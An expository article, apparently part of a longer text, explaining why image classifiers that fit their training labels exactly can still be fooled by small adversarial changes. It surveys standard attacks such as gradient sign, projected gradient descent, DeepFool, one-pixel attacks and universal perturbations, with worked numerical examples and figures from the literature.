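# Why classifiers that fit their training labels exactly can still be fragile to small input changes

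## Exact fit, small changes and stability: the basic terms

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a label such as "dog". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's answers match the labels in a collection of examples. A network can match all of these labels and also do well on new photographs, yet a change too faint for a person to see can switch its answer from "dog" to "ostrich". The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and much of the disagreement between them depends on what exactly counts as fitting, as an error and as a small change.

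### Training error, test error and adversarial risk

A training set consists of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where xᵢ is a vector of d numbers, such as pixel values, and yᵢ is its recorded label. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) lays out the standard setting, in which these pairs and all future ones are independent draws from a single probability distribution. The training error of a classifier h is the share of training examples on which h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ. Its test error is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a new pair (x, y), which researchers estimate on held-out examples. Exact fit, or interpolation, means the training error is zero.

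Adversarial risk adds an opponent who may move the input a little. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, write c(x) for the true label of x and define the risk at size r as

Risk_r(h) = Pr[ some x′ within distance r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ].

At r = 0 this is the ordinary test error, provided the recorded labels are true. It can only grow as r grows.

An artificial example in the plane shows how the three quantities differ. Inputs (s, t) are uniformly distributed over two unit squares. In both squares s runs from 0 to 1, while t runs from 1 to 2 in one and from −2 to −1 in the other. The true label is the sign of t. A plain classifier returns the sign of t everywhere. A striped classifier does the same except on ten vertical strips, each 0.002 wide and centred at s = 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, where it returns the opposite sign. Twenty random training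 points have about a two-thirds chance of missing every strip, in which case both classifiers fit them exactly.

| | Plain classifier | Striped classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0% | 0% |
| Test error | 0% | 2% |
| Adversarial risk at r = 0.02 | 0% | 42% |
| Adversarial risk at r = 0.05 | 0% | 100% |

The ten strips together cover 2% of the width, so the test error is 2%. With a margin of 0.02 on either side, each strip covers 0.042 of the width, so 42% of the width is in a strip or within 0.02 of one. At r = 0.05, every input is in a strip or within r of one.

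Exact fit means that h satisfies n equations, h(xᵢ) = yᵢ. Both classifiers satisfy the same twenty equations, which do not constrain h at any other point. As Belkin notes, infinitely many functions minimise the training error. A training method tends to reach some of these functions rather than others. This tendency is called its implicit bias, and exact fit alone does not determine it.

Zero test error does not guarantee stability either, because a perturbed input may be unlike anything the distribution produces. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give an example in which all the data lie on a line. As a numerical illustration, suppose inputs are points (s, t), the data lie on the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), the true label is the sign of s, and the classifier returns the sign of 0.1s + 0.995t. The classifier is right on every input that can occur, but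 its decision boundary runs almost parallel to the data, and every data point is within about 0.1 of it.

A classifier that fits its training labels exactly need not be fragile. Petersen and Zech also prove that if no two training points with different labels coincide, some network fits all the training points and has no adversarial example closer to a training point than half the smallest distance between oppositely labelled points. The theorem does not establish that training will find such a network, and its guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the training points.

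### Networks that fit random labels

A classifier can fit its training labels exactly even when the labels have no relation to the inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on the true data and again on a copy in which they had replaced every label with a random one. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. They used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The figures below come from runs without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout, the usual methods for reducing overfitting.

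| Network and dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three-layer perceptron, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three-layer perceptron, CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

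Networks trained on random labels necessarily do no better than guessing on the test set. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption, while test error rose towards 90%. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. Even with true labels, the two CIFAR10 networks in the table both fit the training set exactly but differ by 33 percentage points in test accuracy.

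A short theorem in the same paper explains why capacity is no obstacle: a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can take any prescribed values at n distinct points in d dimensions. The network has the form

f(x) = w₁·max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ·max(a·x − bₙ, 0).

The construction uses a direction a along which the n points have different projections. The points are numbered in order of projection, and each threshold bⱼ lies just before the j-th point, so the j-th term is zero at all earlier points. This means w₁ sets the value at the first point, w₂ corrects the value at the second without changing the first, and so on up to wₙ. For CIFAR10, where the networks received 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, 2n + d is 102,352 weights, compared with 1,649,402 in the small Inception network.

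The construction also suggests why an exact fit can be fragile. If two points with different labels have nearly equal projections, f must change steeply between them, and a small change to the input in the direction of a can change the predicted label. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy only on unaltered images, so their experiment is evidence about what exact fit implies for test error but not about robustness.

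### The size and the support of a change

Write v for the change, so that the altered input is x + v. A norm measures its size, and three are in common use:

- L2, the Euclidean length: ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + … + v_d²)
- L-infinity, the largest change to one coordinate: ‖v‖∞ = max |vᵢ|
- L0, the number of coordinates changed: ‖v‖₀ = the number of i with vᵢ ≠ 0 (strictly a count and no true norm, though the name has stuck)

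The support of v is the set of coordinates it changes, supp(v) = {i : vᵢ ≠ 0}, so the L0 norm of v is the size of its support. A change can be small in one norm and large in another. Adding 0.01 to all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01, an L2 norm of 0.28 and an L0 norm of 784. Adding 0.28 to a single pixel instead gives the same L2 norm, but an L-infinity norm of 0.28 and an L0 norm of 1.

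Most adversarial perturbations are made for one input, but a universal perturbation is a single v that changes the classifier's answer on many inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that very small ones exist for the best image networks of the time. The review *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines a universal perturbation by two conditions, ‖v‖ ≤ ε and Pr[h(x + v) ≠ h(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, where ε limits the size of v and δ is the largest share of inputs on which the answer may stay the same. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), a popular choice is an L-infinity limit of 10/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is ten steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale.

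Every input can have a harmful change of its own even when no universal one exists. In the striped example, the adversarial risk at r = 0.05 is 100%, but no single shift shorter than 1 alters more than 4% of the answers, because it can move at most 2% of inputs into the strips and 2% out of them. Each input does have a range of changes that work. For example, moving the point (0.10, 1.5) to the right by any distance between 0.049 and 0.051 puts it in a strip. A set of changes like this, in which every member succeeds, is called a perturbation family.

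### Harmful changes, random noise and changes of the true label

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier wrong without changing the true label. Shifting every input in the striped example by 0.02 in a random direction leaves the error rate at 2%, because random shifts move inputs out of the strips as often as into them. An opponent who knows where the strips are can raise the error rate to 42% with shifts of the same length. Belkin compares such pockets of error to raisins in a loaf, because they take up almost no volume and random changes miss them, but a targeted search finds them easily.

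The condition on the true label is harder to check. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature. The first compares the classifier's answer on the altered input, h(x′), with its original answer h(x), the second with the original input's true label c(x), and the third with the altered input's true label c(x′). Only the third guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the altered input. If a classifier is correct everywhere, a small change that moves an input across the border between two true classes will correctly change its answer, but this would be a successful attack under the first two definitions.

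The three coincide if the classifier is right about x and no permitted change alters the true label. Experiments on images usually assume the second condition because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, nobody has labels for the perturbed points. This assumption is safe for changes that people cannot see, but becomes doubtful as the permitted size grows. Petersen and Zech include both conditions in their definition of an adversarial example. Under their definition, the striped classifier is open to attack on 40% of inputs at r = 0.02, which excludes the 2% inside the strips that it already misclassifies.

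### Output margin and distance in input space

For two classes, a network typically computes a real-valued score f(x) and returns its sign. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches, {x : f(x) = 0} in the ordinary case. The robust radius of x is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different answer,

ρ(x) = inf { ‖v‖ : h(x + v) ≠ h(x) },

where "inf" means the greatest lower bound, in case no single v attains the minimum. For the striped classifier the robust radius of (0.10, 1.5) is 0.049, although the border between the true classes is 1.5 away.

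The output margin is a different quantity from the robust radius. With two classes it is |f(x)|, and with more it is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. A large output margin does not by itself show that a classifier is robust, though people often read it as a sign of safety. Multiplying f by ten makes every output margin ten times as large, but 10f(x) has the same sign as f(x) at every input, so the decision boundary and every robust radius stay the same.

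For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. Take f(s, t) = 3s + 4t − 5 at the point (3, 4). The score is 20 and the length of w is 5, so the distance is 4. Multiplying f by ten raises the score to 200 and the length of w to 50, so the distance is still 4.

For a general score the Lipschitz constant plays the part of ‖w‖₂. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input,

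L = sup |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs x ≠ x′.

If the score at x has the right sign and size m, a change to x shorter than m/L moves the score by less than m, so it cannot flip the sign. Petersen and Zech state this as a guarantee that x has no adversarial example closer than m/L. Multiplying the score by ten also multiplies m and L by ten, so m/L stays the same. This distance is only a lower bound on the true robust radius at x, which can be far larger because L is the score's steepest slope anywhere in the input space.

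Training can increase the margin without moving the decision boundary. Belkin points out that cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, reaches zero only when the scores become infinite. Once a network fits every example, training can still lower the loss by enlarging the weights in the last layer.

### The discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x and a chosen wrong label, then searched for the shortest v, in the L2 norm, that made the network assign that label to x + v while all pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. The search was approximate, so the lengths they report are upper limits on the shortest ones.

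Their clearest example of exact fit is a pair of networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both had a training error of 0%, and their test errors were 1.54% and 1.64%. Perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 to 0.065 reduced their accuracy to 0%. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, so for 784-pixel images these figures correspond to L2 lengths of about 1.6 to 1.8. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a greater length, about 2.8, but left the error of the same networks at 0%, so direction mattered more than size. That error figure presumably refers to training images, since the networks misclassify some test images even without noise. For AlexNet, a much larger network for photographs, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

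Many of the altered images also fooled networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained on a separate set of examples, which is evidence against the idea that each network's errors are an accident of its own training set. Depth is not the only cause either, since *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stresses that the 2013 results included simple linear classifiers with the same weakness. Petersen and Zech point to earlier studies of adversarial examples outside deep learning, and Diochnos and colleagues trace the field back to at least 2005.

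Szegedy and colleagues also computed upper bounds on each layer's Lipschitz constant. They noted that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not prove that any exist.

To explain how a network could do so well on test images and so badly on inputs close to them, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" conjectured that adversarial inputs have extremely low probability and yet are dense, like the rational numbers among the reals. This cannot be literally true of a network with a continuous score, because wherever the score is nonzero and has the right sign, it keeps that sign throughout some small ball, which therefore contains no errors. The conjecture is workable if it means that errors fill very little of the space but lie within a short distance of almost every input, as with the striped classifier.

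## How perturbations are found, and which inputs they touch

Random changes to an input seldom fool a network, so an attacker needs to know which direction to change it in. For a linear classifier, the weights give the best direction exactly, and most attacks on neural networks use the same method on a local linear approximation of the network.

### The linear case

Suppose a classifier has the score f(x) = w·x + b with w = (4, 3, 0), and an input has a score of 2. To reach the decision boundary, a change v must lower the score by 2, so 4v₁ + 3v₂ = −2. The third coordinate has zero weight, so changing it doesn't affect the score. Many changes satisfy the equation, and the norm determines which is smallest. Useful norms here are L2, L-infinity and L1, the sum of the absolute changes |v₁| + … + |v_d|.

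| Norm | Smallest change | Size | Coordinates it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.32, −0.24, 0) | 0.4 | first and second |
| L-infinity | (−2/7, −2/7, 0) | 2/7, about 0.286 | first and second |
| L1 | (−0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | first only |

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general formula for the distance to the boundary in the Lp norm, |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. It follows from Hölder's inequality, which implies that a change v can move the score by at most ‖w‖_q · ‖v‖_p. For L2, the divisor is the Euclidean length of w, which is 5. For L-infinity it is the sum of the absolute weights, 7, and for L1 it is the largest absolute weight, 4. A change of size |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q in the most effective direction reaches the boundary, and a slightly larger one crosses it.

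The choice of norm also affects which coordinates change. L-infinity counts only the largest change, so once one coordinate has moved by some amount, moving another by the same amount adds nothing to the size. The smallest L-infinity change that flips the label therefore moves every coordinate with nonzero weight. The smallest L2 change moves each coordinate in proportion to its weight. L1 adds up all the changes, so the smallest L1 change moves only the coordinate with the greatest weight. On an image with thousands of pixels, the smallest L2 and L-infinity changes typically alter almost all of them, while the smallest L1 change alters very few.

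The L0 norm counts the coordinates that change, regardless of how far they move. Its minimum in this example is 1, because moving either the first coordinate by 0.5 or the second by 2/3 is enough. Limits on the coordinates can make the smallest support larger. If no coordinate may move by more than 0.3, the first can lower the score by only 1.2. The second must then move by about 0.267 to lower it by the remaining 0.8, so the smallest support has two coordinates.

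### Gradient searches on networks

Close to an input x, a network's nonlinear score is approximately f(x) + ∇f(x)·v. The gradient ∇f(x) takes the place of w, and finding it takes little computation with backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training.

The gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applies the L-infinity answer once. It uses the gradient of the training loss J, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability:

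v = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

Every input coordinate moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, this is the most damaging change that moves no coordinate by more than ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of ε = 0.25 raised a logistic regression model's error in telling handwritten 3s and 7s apart from 1.6% to 99%. The same paper reports that a maxout network, a type of deep network, had an error of 89.4% on the MNIST test set at this ε, and that its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of 0.25 per pixel is visible, but people can still read the digits.

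When the score is curved, a single gradient step can miss a perturbation that changes the predicted class. Suppose the class depends on the sign of f(s, t) = 1 − s − 4t², and each coordinate can change by up to 0.5 from the input (0, 0), where the score is 1. The slope in t is zero at this input, so the gradient sign method changes only s and reaches (0.5, 0), where the score is still positive, at 0.5. The point (0.5, 0.5) is also within the limit and has a score of −0.5.

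Projected gradient descent, as described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), takes many small steps instead.

1. Start at a random point within the permitted distance ε of x.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current point, and move each coordinate by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the permitted set. Under the L-infinity norm, this means resetting any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value.
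4. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then start again from another random point.

In the example, a search that starts exactly at (0, 0) stays on the line t = 0 and fails. Almost any random start has a nonzero t, so the loss has a slope in t and the steps lead to (0.5, 0.5) or (0.5, −0.5).

To see how much the starting point matters on real networks, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR10 images. The searches ended at widely separated points, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that the search could have missed isolated points with a much higher loss.

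Both of these methods work within a fixed limit ε, whereas DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. At each step, it replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point. For every other label k, it estimates the distance at which k would overtake the original label by dividing the gap between the two scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then moves to the nearest of these approximate boundaries and repeats until the answer changes. For two classes, these steps are Newton's method for finding a zero of f. Because the steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it, DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02 at the end.

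Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the gradient sign method and the 2013 search by Szegedy and colleagues. The figures below are the average L2 length of the change divided by the L2 length of the image.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | Gradient sign | 2013 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
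| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | no figure |

On the CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took about 1.1 seconds per image, while the 2013 search took more than 50. Comparing perturbations by L2 length puts the gradient sign method at a disadvantage, because it minimises L-infinity size instead. The gradient sign method also used a single ε for each dataset, large enough to change 90% of the answers, whereas DeepFool fitted the length to each image.

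DeepFool does not guarantee the shortest change either. From (0, 0) in the example above, it follows the slope in s to (1, 0), a distance of 1. The boundary also passes through (0, 0.5), and the nearest point on it is about 0.48 away.

### Failed searches and exact verification

A successful attack proves that the robust radius is no larger than the change it found, but a failed attack proves nothing about the radius, because it may have missed a change that works. For example, let a network with one hidden unit compute f(s) = 1 − 10·max(s − 0.4, 0), with the input at s = 0 and changes of up to 0.6 allowed in either direction. The gradient is zero at the input, so the gradient sign method and DeepFool have no direction to follow. Projected gradient descent succeeds only if it starts above 0.4, in the top sixth of the allowed interval, so ten random starts all fail with a probability of about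 16%. The classifier is still fragile to changes of this size, since f(0) = 1 and f(0.6) = −1.

The Lipschitz bound m/L guarantees a radius of at least 1/10 here. The true radius lies somewhere between 1/10 and the length of the shortest change that an attack has found.

Exact verification either finds a harmful change within a given limit or proves that none exists. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each of which returns max(z, 0) and is therefore linear as long as it stays on or stays off. A verifier can divide the permitted set into cases according to which units are on, then use linear programming to find the lowest score in each case. In the example, f is always 1 when the unit is off. When the unit is on, f(s) = 5 − 10s, which reaches zero at s = 0.5, so the robust radius is exactly 0.5. The verifier would prove that no harmful change exists for a limit of 0.45, and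 would return one for a limit of 0.6.

The problem is hard because k units that could each be on or off within the permitted set give up to 2ᵏ cases. Solvers avoid listing them all by giving each uncertain unit a variable that must be 0 or 1 (a mixed-integer program) and discarding whole groups of cases at once, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with k. Each run also settles the question for only one input and one perturbation size.

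For large networks, researchers usually run several different attacks and count an input as robust only if every attack fails. The resulting accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. In 2020, Croce and Hein published a widely used collection of attacks that need no hand-tuned settings, and *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still cites it.

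### Changing as few pixels as possible

In the linear example, we could find the smallest set of coordinates to change by ranking them by how far each can move the score. This fails for a network because pixels interact. Two pixels may change the answer together even if neither does much alone, so the best single pixel may not belong to the best pair. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels, so an exhaustive search over sets of five would have to check about 9.3 trillion sets. The gradient of the L0 norm doesn't help the search either, because the count of changed coordinates stays constant until one returns exactly to its original value. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

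In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) allowed one pixel to change by any amount. They searched for the change with differential evolution, which needed only the network's output probabilities, not its gradients. Each of the 400 candidates consisted of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. In each round, the search combined randomly chosen candidates to make 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaced its parent if it did better. The search ran for at most 100 rounds.

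On CIFAR-10 images from the website Kaggle, changing one pixel altered the answers of three networks on 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53% of the images tested. That test set included images that were already blurred, rotated or otherwise distorted. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, a more restricted version of the attack had success rates of 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. For AlexNet on ImageNet, the rate was 16.04%. The original CIFAR-10 test set is the better guide to ordinary images, and the attack failed on about two thirds or more of the images in it.

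Sensitivity to one strong change and sensitivity to many weak ones are separate properties. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network vulnerable to ordinary attacks may resist one-pixel changes, and vice versa. The linear formulas show why, since the L-infinity distance depends on the sum of all the absolute weights, while the effect of changing a single coordinate depends only on that coordinate's weight.

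SparseFool is much faster because it replaces the L0 norm with L1 and treats the decision boundary as nearly flat close to the input. Each round has three steps.

1. Run DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary, and use the gradients there to compute w, the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
2. Replace the boundary with a flat surface through that point. Change the coordinate with the largest weight in w until the input reaches the surface or the pixel reaches the end of its range. In the second case, move on to the coordinate with the next largest weight.
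3. Check the network's answer. If it has not changed, the boundary must have curved away, so start another round from the new point.

Modas and colleagues first tried DeepFool with the L1 norm and no limit on pixel values. On VGG-16, an ImageNet network, it changed almost every classification by altering an average of 0.037% of the pixels, but many of the new values were impossible. When they clipped these values to the valid range, the success rate fell to 13%. SparseFool keeps values within the range throughout, and it changed the network's classification of every image in a sample of 4,000 by altering a median of 0.18% of the pixels. Random changes to a similar number of pixels changed the classifications of only 10% to 18% of images across the four ImageNet networks they tested.

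They also compared SparseFool with Su and colleagues' evolutionary search, which they started at one pixel and allowed more pixels until it succeeded. The table gives the median share of pixels changed and the average time per image. Because the evolutionary search takes a lot of computation, they ran it on only 100 images.

| Network and dataset | SparseFool | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
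| LeNet, MNIST | 1.66%, 0.14 s | 9.43%, 310.2 s |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 1.07%, 0.34 s | 0.15%, 102.7 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.27%, 0.69 s | 0.20%, 167.4 s |

SparseFool changed fewer pixels than the evolutionary search on MNIST, but six to seven times as many on CIFAR-10. Neither method reliably finds the smallest set of pixels that will change the classifier's output, so both sets of figures are upper limits on the number needed. For some networks of fixed size, changing two input coordinates can provably be enough.

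SparseFool often selects pixels in parts of the image that matter to people too. In photographs of animals, the pixels tend to lie around the head, and when the network's answer changes from "bird" to "plane", they can resemble parts of an aircraft. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, describes this link between location and meaning as qualitative. The exact positions vary from network to network, and the changes transfer poorly. Among three ImageNet networks, changes made for one altered another's answers on 8% to 28% of images.

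More recent attacks apply gradients to the L0 problem by replacing the count with a smooth substitute, such as the sum of vᵢ² / (vᵢ² + σ) over all coordinates, which approaches the number of nonzero vᵢ as σ shrinks to zero. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* cites σ-zero, a gradient-based L0 attack that appeared at a conference in 2025. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents a new attack for testing robustness to changes in a few pixels and cites two other recent methods, Sparse-PGD and GreedyPixel. GreedyPixel does not need access to the network's gradients. Because the L0 problem is NP-hard, careful evaluators run several such attacks and keep the smallest support any of them finds.

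The limits in use also differ widely between norms. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives common choices for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2, 24 for L1 and 360 for L0. The L0 limit corresponds to 120 pixels of three colour values each, or about 12% of the image. The paper also finds that the loss is much more jagged over the set of permitted L0 changes, partly because two such changes can be very large and affect entirely different pixels. With colour values between 0 and 1, they can be up to about 27 apart in L2 distance, whereas two changes within the L2 limit of 0.5 are at most 1 apart.

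### One change for many images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* also uses DeepFool as the main component of its algorithm, which builds a single universal perturbation v from a set of sample images.

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If v already changes the network's answer on x, skip it. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find a short extra change that takes x + v across the decision boundary, and add this change to v.
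3. If v is now larger than the permitted size, project it back to the nearest vector within the limit.
4. Keep passing through the images until v changes the answers on the desired share of them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the perturbation v from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with an L-infinity limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. They added v to 50,000 validation images not used in the search. The fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changed, ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. It was 84.0% for ResNet-152, the deepest of the six networks. The fooling rate differs from the error rate because some of the original predictions were already wrong.

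A search using only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still found a perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's answers on more than 30% of the validation images. A perturbation made for VGG-19 also changed at least 53% of the answers from each of the other five networks.

Universal perturbations change nearly every pixel, but their effect comes from small areas, so the set of changed pixels is a poor guide to which ones affect the prediction. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) made perturbations that push a ResNet-18 towards a chosen class, using a ten-class version of ImageNet. They tested random 80 × 80 patches of these perturbations on their own. The patches that looked most like the target class, such as patterns resembling a bird, were the most effective. The universal perturbations also kept some of their effect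 when shifted across the image, while perturbations made for a single image did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

A second method looks for the input change that most disturbs one of the network's hidden layers, without using the decision boundary. It assumes that the disturbance will carry through to the output. If J(x) is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to the input, a small change v changes those outputs by about J(x)v. The method chooses v, at a fixed size, to make J(x)v as large as possible across a batch of images. When the sizes of v and J(x)v are both L2 lengths, the best v is the leading singular vector of the batch's stacked Jacobians. Power iteration finds it by repeatedly multiplying v by the stacked matrix and then by its transpose, rescaling each time. Khrulkov and Oseledets introduced this approach in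 2018 for changes that affect every pixel.

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, made v sparse by keeping only its largest entries after each multiplication and gradually reducing how many they kept. They computed v from 256 ImageNet images and limited it to 5% of the pixels. The table compares the sparse attack's fooling rates with those of the 2018 method.

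| Network | Sparse, 5% of pixels | Dense, all pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 94.84% | 35.93% |
| DenseNet-161 | 89.11% | 34.25% |
| Inception-v3 | 85.04% | 27.88% |
| ViT base (a vision transformer) | 52.50% | 26.01% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 15.22% | 13.49% |

The sparse changes could use the full pixel range, while the dense ones were limited to 10/255 per pixel. Before clipping, a full-strength change to 5% of the pixels has about 5.7 times the L2 length of a 10/255 change to every pixel, so the table does not show that sparse changes are more efficient. The rates in the table also differ greatly between architectures, although the low rate for EfficientNet-B3 could mean either that the network is stable or that this search works poorly on it.

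### How many directions work, and how many do nothing

A single classifier can have several distinct harmful perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues produced five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet by presenting the images in different orders. The cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

One way to measure such a family is to count how many mutually perpendicular changes of length r alter the answer on a given input. For a linear classifier whose boundary is at distance ρ from the input, a change of length r succeeds only if the cosine of its angle to the shortest route to the boundary is at least ρ/r. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most (r/ρ)² of these changes can succeed. In the example with w = (4, 3, 0), ρ is 0.4. A length of 0.7 gives (0.7/0.4)² ≈ 3.06, so three perpendicular changes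 can all succeed when each makes the same angle with the shortest route. Each then lowers the score by about 2.02.

The same calculation gives a rough figure of 1,500 directions for ImageNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random change needs an L2 length of about 20,000 to alter the answer on a typical image, which is roughly √d times the distance to the boundary, where d is the number of coordinates. Their universal perturbations had a length of 2,000, so (r/ρ)² is about d/100, or 1,500 for an image with 150,000 coordinates. The estimate assumes that the boundary stays flat out to almost 40 times its distance from the image, which is doubtful. Mądry and colleagues also found successful changes that pointed partly against the loss gradient, which could not happen with a flat boundary.

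To look for directions that many images share, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest harmful changes for many images on CaffeNet and computed their 100 leading singular vectors. A random vector of length 2,000 in the subspace spanned by these vectors changed the answers on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector in the whole space. The researchers chose the figure of 100 dimensions; it is not a measured limit. Explaining why different images share these directions requires studying the shape of the decision boundary.

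Some directions have no effect at all. In the linear example, adding any multiple of (0, 0, 1) or (3, −4, 0) leaves the score at 2. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) call such changes harmless in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*. For a linear layer with matrix A and n inputs, the harmless changes form the nullspace {v : Av = 0}, whose dimension is n minus the rank of A. ReLUs can make other changes harmless too, depending on the input. A ReLU that receives −2 returns zero, and still returns zero if a change raises its input by up to 2 or lowers it by any amount.

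Chen and colleagues tested such harmless changes on CIFAR-10. Even at 32 times their base size, the changes moved the network's outputs by less than 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error, while Gaussian noise of the same size moved the outputs by about 5.0. Adding a harmless change to an adversarial one does not alter the adversarial change's effect, so every adversarial perturbation of such a network belongs to a continuous family that can include perturbations far larger than the shortest one. A large harmless change can also make the image unrecognisable to a person without changing the network's answer.

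Some networks have no harmless subspace at their input. Many convolutional layers have at least as many outputs as inputs. If the first layer does, and the columns of its weight matrix are linearly independent, its nullspace contains only the zero vector. An input change can then be exactly harmless only if later layers remove its effect.

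## Fitting wrong labels

Fitting wrong labels can make any kind of classifier fragile, not just neural networks. A classifier that fits all its training labels exactly gives the wrong answer on each mislabeled training input. Any correctly classified input close to one of these is only a small change away from an error.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. Some training examples carry a wrong label.
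2. The classifier fits the training set exactly, so it returns the wrong label at each of these examples.
3. Many fresh inputs x lie within distance r of a mislabelled example xᵢ that has the same true label as x.

The change v = xᵢ − x, whose size is at most r, therefore moves x to an input that the classifier gets wrong. The true label is the same for x and xᵢ, so v is an adversarial perturbation in the strict sense.

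The premise that some training labels are wrong holds even for standard datasets. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) reports mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The premise that the classifier fits these wrong labels follows from the definition of exact fit. The premise about distance is harder to establish because it depends on how tightly the data cluster.

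Suppose wrong labels fall at random on a share η of n training examples, and a neighbourhood of x has probability p under the data distribution. Each training example then has a probability of ηp of being both mislabelled and inside the neighbourhood, so

Pr[at least one mislabelled example in the neighbourhood] = 1 − (1 − ηp)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−ηpn).

With 60,000 examples, 1% of them mislabelled, a neighbourhood holding 0.1% of the data contains 0.6 mislabelled examples on average and has about a 45% chance of containing at least one. Ten times as much data at the same noise rate raises that chance to 99.8%. If the neighbourhood holds only 0.001% of the data, the chance with 60,000 examples is 0.6%. Most of the doubt about this explanation concerns p, the neighbourhood's share of the data, because a neighbourhood limited to changes people can't see may contain almost no other images.

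### Why test error can stay low

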